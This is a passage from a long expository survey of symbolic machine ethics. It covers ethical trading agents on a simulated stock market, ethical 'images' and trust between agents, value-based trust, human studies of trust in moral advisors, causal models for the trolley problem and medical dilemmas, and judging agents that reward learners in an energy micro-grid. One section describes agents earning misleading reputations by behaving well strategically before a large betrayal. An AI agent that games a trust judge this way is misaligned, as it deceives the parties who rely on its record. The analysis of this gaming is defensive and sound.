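| Legrand | 12,948 | 12,284 | 25,232 | 48.1% |
| All | 26,855 | 25,561 | 52,416 | 100% |

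The article gives 23%, 28%, 0% and 49%, which are close enough to leave its conclusions unchanged. It does not specify whose transactions the table counts. They cannot be everyone's, because every purchase on a market is also a sale, and here purchases exceed sales by 1,294. The random and zero-ethics agents also had no reason to avoid EDF. The table therefore probably covers only the ethical agents, who would have made about 524 transactions each per simulation.

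The zero for EDF confirms that the program worked as intended over tens of thousands of decisions. It shows little else, because the result follows from the settings. One rule classes EDF as immoral, and none of the principles that Cointe and colleagues spell out permits an immoral action.

The figure for Legrand is harder to interpret. Cointe and colleagues attribute it to the FSC label, which adds a moral motive to the search for profit. An even split among the three permitted stocks would put a third of the trader's transactions in Legrand, so 48.1% does look like a preference. But Legrand may have offered more trading opportunities, for instance because its averages crossed more often. A matching table for the zero-ethics agents would settle this, but the article doesn't include one. Another test would be to move the label from Legrand to Accor and see whether the preference moved with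 it.

The table also cannot show which judgment rule the traders used. The Robin Hood rule would have let them trade Accor and AB Science only when no trade in Legrand was right, while the printed 2017 rule would have let them trade those stocks at any time. More than half of their transactions were in those two stocks, which is compatible with either rule.

Neither experiment measures how much ethical behavior costs the traders. An ethical agent gives up every profitable trade in EDF. It may also give up profit when it chooses Legrand over another stock, because it classes trades only as desired or not. It therefore prefers buying Legrand for a tiny expected gain to buying Accor for a large one. Comparing the final portfolios of ethical and zero-ethics agents would give a first estimate, though only for this basic strategy. In 2016, Cointe and colleagues wrote that they could not yet say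 what ethical behavior would cost a trader with a state-of-the-art strategy, or how a given population of ethical agents would affect a market.

The agents in both experiments judge only their own options, although they could also judge one another. They can see which agent placed each executed order, along with its stock, price and volume, whereas real exchanges usually keep traders anonymous. Cointe and colleagues suggested in 2016 that an authority could use judgments of other traders to monitor a market, or a fund could use them to deal only with ethical traders. They added such judgments in later work on the same kind of market, including *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*.

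## From repeated judgments to trust

A fund that lets another trader place its orders needs to know how that trader usually behaves, and one trade is poor evidence of that. In 2017, Cointe and colleagues extended their judgment process from single acts to behavior over a period. The judge checks each of another agent's acts, combines the verdicts into a score called an image, and uses the image to decide whether to trust that agent. *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* adds that the judge then uses this trust to cooperate. In their 2017 article, Cointe and colleagues say the purpose is to let an agent find partners it can work with without breaking its own principles.

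### From acts to images

In this model, an agent's behavior is the set of actions it performed between two times, t0 and t. The judge asks whether each action was right when the agent did it. It uses its own beliefs, moral rules and principles, so in the basic case it repeats a blind judgment many times. Actions that pass go into a conforming set and the others into a non-conforming set. The ethical image is the weighted share that conforms:

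```
ethical image = total weight of conforming actions / total weight of all observed actions
```

The result lies between 0 and 1, and the judge converts it into a word. On the scale in a lecture by Bonnet (2023), *Introduction to ethics in artificial agents*, an agent below 0.4 is "faulty", one between 0.4 and 0.6 is "neutral", and one above 0.6 is "conformant". The judge can store that word as a belief and use it in its moral rules.

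Suppose an environmentalist trader judges ten trades made by another trader: five in Legrand, two in Accor and three in EDF. The judge would have made the Legrand and Accor trades itself, but it never trades EDF. The Legrand and Accor trades are worth €10 each and the EDF trades €50 each.

| Trades | Conform? | Total weight if all trades count equally | Total weight if trades count by value |
|---|---|---|---|
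| 5 in Legrand | Yes | 5 | 50 |
| 2 in Accor | Yes | 2 | 20 |
| 3 in EDF | No | 3 | 150 |
| Image | | 7/10 = 0.70 | 70/220 = 0.32 |

For the same ten trades, the trader is conformant if the trades are weighted equally and faulty if they are weighted by value. The formula accepts any weights, so the designer has to decide which acts matter most. Weighting by value makes sense if the harm grows with the money invested. It makes less sense for lying, since a lie about a small sum can reveal as much about an agent as a lie about a large one.

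The image also depends on who is judging. A judge with no objection to nuclear power might approve of all ten trades and give the trader an image of 1. Both judges could be applying their ethics correctly to the same record. An image therefore measures how well one agent's conduct fits another agent's ethics, and judges who share images without sharing their ethics could badly mislead each other.

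The definition has a technical flaw. Because behavior is a set, an agent that performs exactly the same action twice gets credit or blame for it only once. If the action was right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, it belongs to both the conforming and non-conforming sets. The example above avoids both problems by counting every trade separately.

A moral image works the same way but uses only the theory of the good. The judge picks a set of moral rules and, apparently, a minimum moral rating that an act must reach. It can then keep several images of one agent. If none of the ten trades manipulated prices, the trader could have a perfect image for market conduct and a poor one for the environment.

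Judges can also form images of groups. Cointe and colleagues suggest that an agent could judge an organization by its members' behavior before deciding whether to join. A group's image, too, depends on how the judgments are combined. If the judge approves of all 90 of Little John's acts and none of Friar Tuck's 10, pooling their acts gives the pair an image of 0.9, while averaging their two images gives 0.5.

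### The decision to trust

An image summarizes an agent's past behavior, but trusting the agent also requires expectations about its future behavior. Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, adopts a definition of trust as the intention to accept vulnerability because one expects good intentions or behavior from someone else. Cooperation usually requires accepting this vulnerability, because a partner might contribute too little or take too much. Kuipers also cites an older model in which people seem trustworthy because of their ability, benevolence and integrity. Of these three, an ethical image comes closest to measuring integrity. It does not measure ability, so a trader with an image of 1 may still lose all the fund's money.

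Cointe and colleagues treat trusting as an action that the agent evaluates like any other, not as an automatic result of a good image. Bonnet calls it an epistemic action, meaning one that produces a belief instead of changing the world. Because trusting is an action, moral rules can apply to it, and designers can give agents values such as indulgence, intransigence and loyalty.

Bonnet describes two such attitudes. A forgiving agent bases its trust only on recent judgments. An intransigent agent trusts only agents whose behavior it judges ethical. If the trader in the example made its three EDF trades first, a forgiving judge that looked only at the last five trades would give it an image of 1.

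A designer could express other attitudes as moral rules. Here are two possible rules in the notation of the judgment process:

```
⟨{image(α, neutral)}, ⟨trust(α), _⟩, moral⟩
⟨{image(α, neutral), lives_depend_on(α)}, ⟨trust(α), _⟩, immoral⟩
```

The first rule approves of trusting an agent with a mixed record, but the second forbids this when lives depend on that agent. Both apply to an ambulance dispatcher with a neutral image, so the judge needs its ethical principles to settle the conflict. If its highest principle is to avoid anything a moral rule forbids, it will not trust the dispatcher.

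Bonnet asks whether it is moral to be uncompromising with agents on which human lives depend. Strictness protects patients from a bad dispatcher, but if there is only one dispatcher, refusing to work with it could also lead to deaths. An agent would need to know its alternatives to answer well.

Cointe and colleagues also want to define shame and let it influence decisions. Their 2017 article describes shame and gratitude as products of the judgments people make of one another, which help to regulate life in society. A program could represent an agent's shame as a belief that another agent has a poor image of it, along with a rule for responding. This would let an agent's past wrongs affect its later choices, which the original judgment process does not do.

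### Testing images on the market

Cointe and colleagues tested the images on their simulated stock market, this time with one market and six assets. As in the earlier runs, the agents could see every trade. Some agents had no ethics, and the ethics of the others varied. A plot in Bonnet's lecture, apparently from the same line of experiments, labels one group of moral agents "eco-responsible" and another "political benevolence".

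The images converged to values consistent with the agents' ethical settings, which is a useful check that the program works. Some convergence was to be expected, because if an agent follows fixed rules in a fairly stable market, the share of its trades that satisfy a given judge will settle as the number of trades grows. The match between the values and the settings is more informative than the convergence itself.

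Even a correct image can mislead a judge about why an agent behaves as it does. In the 2016 version of the market, each random agent traded a single stock. An environmentalist judge counts both buying and selling Legrand as moral, so it would give a random agent assigned to Legrand a perfect moral image. But that agent has no ethics, and if the designers assigned it to EDF, it would behave just as steadily and its image would be very poor.

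In their slides on the experiment, Cointe and colleagues do not report how many trades a judge needed or how often its ratings were wrong. They also do not compare agents that used trust with agents that did not, so it is unclear whether trust benefited any of them. An order book is poorly suited to testing this because it matches orders by price and gives traders no choice of partner. A better test would let agents delegate trades or share information, then measure how often their partners failed them.

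### Ways to earn a misleading image

A judge that has seen only a few acts can easily be wrong. After one trade, it rates every agent as either perfectly conformant or completely faulty. Suppose an agent satisfies the judge half the time, so its long-run image should be neutral. After ten equally weighted trades, there is a 17% chance that at least seven conform, which would put its score above 0.6 and make it conformant. After 100 trades, its chance of scoring above 0.6 is about 2%. The judge could have a moral rule against trusting any agent with fewer than, say, 30 observed trades. This would make mistakes rarer, but honest newcomers would have to wait longer to be trusted.

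The judge must also decide how long old acts count. If they count forever, an agent whose owner has corrected its program may take years to recover its image. If they expire quickly, an agent can misbehave, trade well until those acts expire, and then misbehave again. A judge could let minor faults expire and keep serious ones, but it would then need a rule for which faults are serious, and this rule belongs in its theory of the good.

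An agent can also behave well for strategic reasons. Suppose it makes nine approved trades worth €5 each and then one forbidden trade worth €500. With equal weights, its image is 0.9. Weighting by value lowers its image to 45/545, or about 0.08, but the judge learns this only after the large trade, so weighting cannot prevent the first betrayal. The judge can limit its losses by trusting the agent only with stakes similar to those it has already seen. Nine good trades of €5 would then justify trusting the agent with €10 but not with €500.

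An image also leaves out most of what matters for blame, such as whether the agent foresaw the consequences or acted freely. A forced sale of EDF counts the same in the formula as a free one. This omission matters less when choosing partners than when punishing agents, since an agent that others can easily coerce may be a risky partner even if it is blameless.

The most far-reaching objection is that agents will trust only those who share their ethics. The judge counts an act as conforming when it matches the judge's own ethics, so an agent with a different ethics can follow it perfectly and still have a poor image. Agents will then work with others like themselves, and the model will offer little help to agents that disagree.

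For some tasks, the judge wants this. A green fund has good reason to avoid a manager who sees nothing wrong with the investments the fund rejects. For other tasks, the judge can use a moral image limited to the rules that matter for the task. Robin Hood might hire the Sheriff of Nottingham to guard his gold because the sheriff never steals, even though Robin Hood disapproves of how the sheriff taxes the poor.

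A judge that knows another agent's ethics could also build an image of how consistently that agent follows them. Robin's image of the sheriff might be 0.2 by Robin's ethics and 0.98 by the sheriff's own. Robin could then rely on the sheriff to act as he professes, and plan accordingly. This makes trust possible between agents that disagree, but it requires knowledge that a blind judge does not have.

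### Trust in strangers

If the judge has never seen an agent act, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no image. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019) address this case in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems*. They combine trust based on past reliability with trust based on knowledge of the other agent. When there is no history, only the second remains, and they base it on values. For instance, an architect who shares your love of beauty is a promising choice to design your house.

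Agent A's trust in agent B for a given action is the number of values they share minus the number of A's values that conflict with B's:

```
trust of A in B = |VA ∩ VB| − |VA ⊥ VB|
```

VA and VB are the values each agent considers important for the action. VA ⊥ VB is the set of A's values that have an opposite among B's.

Chhogyal and colleagues use the example of a client who asks a carpenter for a red chair. The carpenter cannot paint, so he has to find a painter. Their calculations use letters for the values, which the following list replaces with names:

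- The client values honesty, durability, tradition and thrift.
- The carpenter values honesty, durability, novelty, fashion and privacy.
- The painter values honesty, novelty and publicity.

Trust in this model need not be mutual. In this example, tradition conflicts with novelty and fashion, and privacy conflicts with publicity. The client shares two values with the carpenter and has one that conflicts with his, so her trust in him is 2 − 1 = 1. His trust in her is 2 − 2 = 0, because two of his values conflict with her love of tradition.

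When the carpenter assesses the painter, the result depends on how he takes the client into account.

| Carpenter's approach | Shared values that count | Conflicts that count | Trust in painter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Honesty (all three share it) | Tradition, privacy | −1 |
| Bold | Honesty, novelty (the painter shares them with either) | Tradition, privacy | 0 |
| Ignores the client | Honesty, novelty | Privacy | 1 |

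The carpenter trusts the painter most when he ignores his client's values. Chhogyal and colleagues prove that ignoring the client or being bold never gives a lower trust score than being cautious. They also note that a bold agent may favor a partner who shares many of its own values but few of its client's. They suggest correcting for this by subtracting the difference between those two numbers from the score. This matters in long chains of delegation, where each agent picks the next and the first client's values can gradually disappear.

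The model counts values without weighing their importance, so it cannot favor one important shared value over several trivial ones. Dividing "honesty" into "truthfulness" and "candor" would raise the client's trust in the carpenter from 1 to 2 without changing anything about him. Chhogyal and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the ranking of values, and suggest comparing the two agents' rankings statistically. They first treat trust as a probability between 0 and 1, but their formula gives whole numbers, which can be negative or greater than 1. They report no experiment.

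Their strongest assumption is that every agent's values are public. In an open system, a dishonest painter would declare whatever values the carpenter wanted. They suggest using the values that A believes B to have, which raises the question of where A gets those beliefs. The image model needs no declared values, but it does need a record of acts. A judge could start with declared values when it meets a stranger and rely more on the image as evidence accumulates.

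Even if agents declared their values honestly, this would not be enough to predict their conduct. Chhogyal and colleagues compare agents' values but not their principles, so they would find two Robin Hoods in perfect agreement even if the two ranked their principles differently and one robbed while the other gave.

### Whom people trust

Chhogyal and colleagues assume that the more values two agents share, the more they should trust each other. Experiments on people support this only in part. In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (2016), Everett, Pizarro and Crockett used the dilemma in which the only way to save five people from a trolley is to push a large stranger off a footbridge. Participants read answers from two people, one who approved of pushing because it is better to save five lives than one, and another who disapproved because killing is "just wrong".

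In the first study, 195 participants rated the person who refused the sacrifice as more moral and more trustworthy. The differences were large, about 1.1 standard deviations. In the second study, 219 participants imagined playing a trust game with each person. They could send the other player any part of 30 cents. The experimenters would multiply the amount sent, and the other player could then return some of the money.

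| Result | Person who refused the sacrifice | Person who approved of it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the money sent | 63% | 40% |
| Share expected back | 43% | 24% |
| Preferred as a partner | 80% | 20% |

Most participants rejected the sacrifice, so they might just have preferred people who agreed with them. Everett and colleagues therefore looked separately at the minority who approved of it. This minority sent both people about the same amount of money and expected more back from the one who disagreed with them, whereas similarity alone would have led them to trust the person who also approved. Among participants who saw nothing wrong with pushing the stranger, 35% preferred a partner who refused to do it, while only 6% of those who found pushing very wrong preferred a partner who approved.

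One possible reason is that a person who rules out certain acts is easier to predict. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman tells Crockett that a consequentialist might decide to break a rule when dealing with you. He asks whether people like deontology itself or just trustworthiness. Crockett replies that people cannot observe one another's thoughts, so they infer trustworthiness from judgments and decisions. A deontological answer would then signal trustworthiness regardless of what the listener thinks of the theory.

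FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* records a successful replication of the main finding by Bostyn and Roets in 2017. The finding does not extend to every case. In *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) note that earlier studies used only a few dilemmas, and they examine whether features such as the risk of death change the result.

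The signal may also be false. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* reports an experiment that used both sides of the trust game to measure how trustworthy people seemed and how much money they actually returned. People who refused the sacrifice seemed more trustworthy than those who accepted it, but they did not return more money. This is a reason for software agents to give more weight to an image based on conduct than to a declared ethics.

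People also seem to judge advice from machines by the moral theory behind it. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) compared human advisors with "artificial moral advisors", AI systems that help people make ethical decisions. Participants trusted the AI advisors less even when the advice was the same. They expected the AI advisors to be more utilitarian, and they trusted utilitarian advisors less, whether human or AI. According to Digital Journal, the preference for advisors who followed moral rules was strongest in dilemmas about direct harm.

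A later study, *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), found a similar pattern among 6,896 participants in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisors more than AI, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. But they still moved their judgments toward the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological.

People sometimes prefer AI advice to human advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared answers from GPT-4, by then an old model, with those of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. The 187 participants, who included scholars and clergy, found the two about equally useful. When they had to choose between them, 57% preferred the AI's advice.

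Participants in Myers and Everett's research who agreed with an AI advisor's decision still expected to disagree with the advisor in the future (also reported by Digital Journal). In Cointe and colleagues' model, by contrast, each act a judging agent agrees with either raises its image of the other agent or keeps that image at its maximum. The participants may have been prejudiced against machines, or they may have recognized that agreeing with one decision reveals little about the principles behind it.

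## A second way to divide the good from the right

The 2016 judgment process does not model causation, so its designers had to supply the verdicts on double effect by hand. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015), by another ETHICAA team, based at the LIP6 laboratory in Paris, presents a program that works out what an act causes. The team tested it on the trolley problem. They objected to earlier programs in which the programmer labeled each killing as intentional or unintentional in advance, because such a program only repeats its programmer's judgment and each new dilemma needs a new program.

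*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) extended this work to eight principles. Like the judgment process, its framework separates the good from the right, but it puts a ban on killing under the right, whereas the judgment process puts it under the good.

### Four linked models

| Model | Works from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
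| Action | The starting situation, the possible events and the acts performed | A timeline of events and facts |
| Causal | The timeline | A record of which events led to which |
| Good | Values or rights, with weights | Ratings of events as good or bad |
| Right | The causal record, any duties and, for some principles, the ratings | A verdict on each act by each principle |

The action and causal models are meant to be free of ethics. The action model uses the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about what happens when, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. Its "fluents" are facts that can change over time, such as "the trolley is on the main track". Each event has fluents as its preconditions and effects. Two rules in answer set programming, simplified here, carry the world from one moment to the next:

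```
holds(F,T+1) :- occurs(E,T), effect(E,F).
holds(F,T+1) :- holds(F,T), not ended(F,T).
```

The first line makes a fluent true after an event that has it as an effect, and the second keeps it true unless the program can derive that something ended it. An action occurs only if an agent performs it, while an automatic event occurs by itself once its preconditions hold. For example, throwing a switch is an action, and the crash that follows is an automatic event.

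The causal model joins these steps into chains. An event leads to a fluent if the fluent is one of its effects and is true afterward. A fluent leads to an event if it is a precondition of that event and the event occurs.

In the 2015 program, the agent can throw a switch or push a man onto the track, and either act kills one person and saves five. If the agent pushes the man, the crash that kills him stops the train before it hits the five. If the agent throws the switch, the five are safe as soon as the train leaves the main track, so the death on the side track plays no part in saving them. The program permits the switch and forbids the push, although no one labelled either death as a means. If the five are on the side track and the one is on the main track, it forbids the switch as well.

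### One doctor, three treatments

Berreby and colleagues test the 2017 framework on a doctor who has three experimental treatments for a disease. The results for every 100 patients are known:

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Thirty of the patients cured by Gamma would die without an organ transplant, and the organs come from the 30 patients whom Gamma kills.

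In the action model, the doctor gives each treatment to 100 patients in a separate simulation. Alpha and Beta lead directly to all their cures and deaths. Gamma leads directly to 20 cures and 30 deaths, and the deaths make the other 30 cures possible. The causal model represents this as a chain from treatment to deaths to cures.

For the model of the good, the doctor has a single value, helpfulness. Curing a patient is helpful, killing one is the opposite, and leaving one unchanged is neither. All patients count equally, so a treatment's score is the number cured minus the number killed: −5 for Alpha, 5 for Beta and 20 for Gamma. The model of the right then applies the eight principles, four of which give these verdicts:

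| Principle | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism: no other act has a higher score | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Least bad consequence: no other act has a milder worst effect | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Ban on killing | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Double effect rules out Alpha because it does more harm than good. It rules out Gamma, which has the best score, because of this rule (again simplified):

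```
forbidden(A) :- leads_to(A,E1), leads_to(E1,E2), bad(E1), good(E2).
```

The rule forbids any act that leads to a bad event which in turn leads to a good one. Suppose a programmer had described Gamma as a treatment that cures 50 people and kills 30. Its score would still be 20, so act utilitarianism would still choose it. Double effect would now permit it too, because the description would no longer include a bad event that leads to a good one.

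The rule is stricter than the doctrine. Berreby and colleagues equate using an event as a means with intending it, and the code counts every bad event with a good result as a means. The rule would therefore forbid a risky operation whenever surgeons transplanted the organs of patients who died in it, even if the surgeons wanted everyone to live.

Gamma is a harder case. Without the transplants it would kill 60 people and cure 20, so the doctor has a reason to choose it only because the deaths are useful. The philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect distinguishes acting *because* a harm will occur from acting *in order to* bring it about. In 2015, Berreby and colleagues suggested this doctrine as a topic for future work. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) formalized it, along with several versions of double effect, in a modal logic.

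Another of the eight principles is Kant's ban on treating people merely as means. The program forbids an act if any of its consequences involves people and is not the act's aim. As printed, the code would forbid a harmless drug that cured 90 patients and left ten unchanged, because the doctor did not aim to leave those ten ill. Kant's formula does not imply this. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that their translation of these principles is only one of many possible.

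### Changing only the good

Because the models are separate, a designer can replace one and keep the rest. Berreby and colleagues give the doctor a theory of the good based on the right to life instead of helpfulness. An event that involves people is now bad if it violates that right and good otherwise. Leaving a patient unchanged therefore counts as much as curing one, and the scores become 60 for Alpha, 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma. Under act utilitarianism, the doctor now chooses Alpha instead of Gamma, and double effect now permits Alpha as well as Beta.

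With 100 patients, each score is 100 minus twice the number of deaths, so cures don't affect it. A drug that did nothing would score the same as one that cured everybody. This results from counting every non-violation as a good, which a believer in rights need not accept. If non-violations were neutral, the scores would be −20, −25 and −30. Act utilitarianism would still choose Alpha, but double effect would forbid all three treatments.

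The separation also helps locate a disagreement. If one doctor prefers Gamma and another Alpha, they may differ about the facts, what is good, or which principle to follow. With access to both programs, one could replace the parts one at a time until the verdicts matched.

An observer who sees only a doctor's choice has less evidence about the values and principle behind it. A doctor who gives Alpha may be a utilitarian who cares about the right to life, or may value helpfulness and follow the principle of least bad consequence. As long as every treatment goes to 100 patients and kills some of them, both doctors will choose the one with the fewest deaths. Their choices can differ when the groups vary in size. If one option treats 100 patients and kills 20, and another treats 200 and kills 25, the utilitarian would treat the larger group and the other doctor the smaller.

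### Causing, enabling and failing to act

The 2017 rules, as printed, follow only events that actually happen. Sparing the five people would not count in the trolley agent's favor, so double effect would forbid throwing the switch, although the 2015 program permits it. The rules also count another agent's free choice as an ordinary consequence.

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, address both problems with four relations:

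| | Automatic event | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Brings about its preconditions | Causes | Enables |
| Removes its preconditions | Prevents | Excludes |

In Constant's dilemma, if the host tells the killer where the fugitive is hiding, the host enables the killer's act and the killer causes the fugitive's death. Under the 2017 rules, the host's answer would have led to the death and so broken a ban on killing. The 2018 model does not trace causation through another agent's choice unless the designer adds a rule to do so. Among legal philosophers, Michael Moore holds that merely enabling another person's wrong does not cause it, whereas John Gardner holds that complicity in a wrong does. The designer can encode Gardner's view in one rule, but then the causal model is no longer free of moral assumptions.

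The 2018 model also includes omissions. An agent omits an action when it could perform the action but does not, so the model can represent a failure to rescue a drowning child. In the medical case, the doctor cannot choose to give no treatment, although the ban on killing seems to call for that option.

Once the program finds a causal link, it can explore other ways events might have gone and apply four tests:

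| Test | Question | Effect of "yes" on responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual validity | If only this choice had been different, would the outcome have changed? | Tends to raise it |
| Cruciality | Was this choice the only way to reach the outcome? | Tends to raise it |
| Extrinsic necessity | Without this choice, was the outcome bound to happen anyway? | Tends to lower it |
| Elicited necessity | After this choice, was it impossible for anyone to stop the outcome? | Tends to raise it |

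Suppose Paul finds an injured driver, gives first aid, takes the driver to safety and calls for help. The driver recovers fully. Had Paul not called, the driver would have recovered only partly, so the call passes the test of counterfactual validity. The call was not crucial, however, because muscle rehabilitation could still have led to a full recovery. The first aid was crucial because the driver would have died without it.

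The tests help in judging responsibility but are not enough to decide it. A gang member who commits a murder can point out that another member would have committed it if he had not, but Berreby and colleagues still think it right to condemn him.

### When there are too many causes

*Éthique et causalité* (Bourgne, 2023) gives the example of three factories that each pour 60 liters of waste into a river, which becomes toxic above 100 liters. Lawyers often use the "but-for" test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Without any one factory, the river would still have received 120 liters, so by this test no factory caused the harm.

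*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the NESS test, from the legal scholar Richard Wright. It counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Any two of the three factories are enough to poison the river, but one alone is not. Each factory is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient pair, so the test counts all three as causes.

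The order of events can also affect who caused a harm. In Sarmiento and colleagues' main example, a factory that makes speakers pollutes a lake and leaves a village without drinking water. Hours later, a factory that makes life-saving medicines discharges waste that would have had the same effect. Only the speaker factory caused the harm, because the water was already undrinkable. If the factories had discharged their waste at the same time, both would have caused it.

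To get this result, the program must count only the changes an event makes. The 2017 rules link an event to any of its listed effects that are true afterward, even those that were already true. Under these rules, the medicine factory would count as a cause of the lake being over its pollution limit. Sarmiento and colleagues correct this and prove that their translation into answer set programming derives exactly the causes that meet their definition. They assume a world without chance and with discrete time steps, and they do not model what the agents know.

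They also keep causation separate from responsibility. The ethical part of the program decides whether the medicines justify some pollution. But a judge that gets the causes wrong may blame the wrong agent. For example, if a hitman shoots someone on the track before the trolley arrives, a program that only compares the situation before and after will attribute the death to whoever controls the switch.

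*Integrating Temporality and Causality into Acyclic Argumentation Frameworks using a Transition System* (2023) uses the same definition of cause in formal argumentation. Other researchers dispute the definition. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) argues that the NESS test is flawed and adds the condition that some alternative to the act would not have produced the outcome by the same route. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) defines causes counterfactually in another logic of action.

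The choice matters less in simple cases. *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on tracing bad outcomes in multi-agent systems, proves that its counterfactual test and the NESS test identify the same contributors in what it calls monotone models, where an extra contributing factor can never undo the outcome. In the river example, removing any two factories would have kept the water safe, so the counterfactual test counts each pair as a joint cause and every factory as a contributor.

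### Where to put "killing is immoral"

The two ETHICAA teams divide the good from the right differently. In the judgment process, moral rules about acts belong to the good. Bonnet lists "killing is evil" and "being courageous is good" as examples of morals. For the LIP6 team, the good covers what makes events valuable, and a ban on killing belongs to the right. The LIP6 division is closer to the usual philosophical distinction.

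The choice affects verdicts in the LIP6 framework. If respect for life is a right within the theory of the good, the utilitarian doctor gives Alpha and kills 20 people, the fewest possible. If it is a ban within the theory of the right, the doctor may not give any of the treatments. Berreby and colleagues base the first approach on what Robert Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights". Nozick himself rejected it because it would allow someone to violate one person's rights to prevent more violations.

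Their own boundary between the good and the right is not entirely clear. Double effect requires that the act not be bad in itself, and the program looks this up in the model of the good. The same objection to lying would therefore be part of the good when the agent applies double effect ("lying is bad in itself") and part of the right when it appears in a code of conduct ("do not lie"). The model of the good also multiplies harms and benefits by weights for the people and values affected, then adds them up across people. Someone who thinks that many small benefits can never outweigh a death would reject that sum before any principle was applied.

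Utilitarianism fits the LIP6 division well, because the good supplies the scores and the right compares them. It fits the judgment process less well, because the published moral ratings are words such as "quite good", which cannot be added up to weigh 50 cures against 30 deaths. A designer would have to supply the numbers and write the comparison into a principle.

The judgment process also handles absolute prohibitions badly. If its highest principle is to avoid any act that a moral rule forbids, and every available act is forbidden, then all the acts tie and the lexicographic rule moves on to the next principle. The agent may end up calling a killing right because it was the best option left. In the LIP6 framework, the ban on killing leaves no permissible treatment. This gives the doctor no guidance, but it matches what an absolutist believes about the case.

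Cointe and colleagues would probably reply that, in their model, only the theory of the right compares an act with the alternatives. "Killing is immoral" involves no such comparison, so by this definition it belongs to the theory of the good. The reply is consistent, but it does not help the absolutist, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever the alternatives. Berreby and colleagues recognize both theories of the right that compare acts and theories of the right that judge each act independently.

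By 2023, the LIP6 team's division had moved closer to Cointe and colleagues'. Bourgne separates the general definition of each principle from "ethical specifications", which contain whatever depends on the domain, including the definitions of the good and of duty. A particular ban on killing would then be stored with the values, much as in the judgment process.

An agent that compares its ethics with another's needs to know which division the other uses. Suppose two agents both refuse to kill, but one stores the ban in its theory of the good and the other in its theory of the right. If they compare only their theories of the good, they will wrongly conclude that they disagree about killing.

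## Judging agents that train learning agents

The agents in the previous sections follow values and principles that a designer wrote in advance, and they do not improve with experience. *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (Chaput, Duval et al., 2021) splits the work between two kinds of agents. Judging agents have explicit moral rules but do not act in the world. They evaluate the actions of learning agents, which have no moral rules of their own and receive the judgments as rewards.

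They made this split because it is hard to specify what an agent should do in every situation, especially when values conflict. It is easier to point out what was unacceptable in what the agent did. The work came from the Lyon-led Ethics.AI project, and Chaput developed it in a doctoral thesis, *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system* (2022).

### Sharing energy in a small grid

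The learners manage electricity for homes, offices and schools in a simulated neighborhood. The buildings share a micro-grid that includes a local power source, such as a wind farm, and each has its own battery. *Apprentissage de comportements éthiques multi-valeurs par combinaison d’agents juges symboliques* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2023), the French journal version, takes the buildings' hourly needs from a year of public data for Anchorage, Alaska.

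At each step, a learner receives 11 numbers. Eight describe the neighborhood, including the available energy and how equal the buildings' comfort is. The other three are private to the learner: its battery level, its last comfort score and its profit from trading energy. The learner then chooses six amounts: how much energy to consume from the micro-grid, consume from its battery, store, give to the micro-grid, buy from the national grid and sell to the national grid.

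A building's comfort depends on how much of its need it meets. In one example, a home needs 1,007 watts and a school needs 122,784. If both consume about 80% of their need, the home's comfort is 0.99 and the school's is 0.89, because schools have a stricter comfort curve. The school counts as one agent in the measure of equality, however many children are in it.

The designers took four values from research on smart grids and rephrased them from a resident's point of view:

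| Value | Moral rule |
|---|---|
| Security of supply | Improving the building's comfort is moral |
| Affordability | Spending too much for the user's budget is immoral |
| Inclusiveness | Making comfort more equal across buildings is moral |
| Environmental sustainability | Limiting exchanges with the national grid is moral |

These values conflict when energy is scarce. Consuming enough for comfort leaves less for the neighbors, and buying from the national grid goes against sustainability and perhaps affordability. Chaput and colleagues set the supply so that most steps involve such a conflict. A few steps have a surplus, which lets the learners build up reserves.

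### Four judges, one value each

The judges are simplified versions of the agents in the 2016 judgment process. They keep moral evaluation and a small theory of the good (value supports and moral rules), but drop desires, capabilities and the theory of the right (ethical principles and their ranking).

The judges are Jason agents on the JaCaMo platform. They make a partially informed judgment, because they receive the same observations as the learner but apply their own rules. Chaput and colleagues note that judges with more data would be more accurate but would intrude further on residents' privacy. They give one rule as a sample, translated here from French:

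```
supports(give_energy(X)) :- X > 0.
```

This rule belongs to the sustainability judge and means that giving any positive amount of energy supports the judge's value. Similar rules define what betrays a value.

### From an action to a reward

Each judge looks at the six amounts separately and rates each one moral, immoral or neutral. The program ignores the neutral ratings and calculates a reward for each judge:

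```
judge's reward = moral ratings / (moral ratings + immoral ratings)
```

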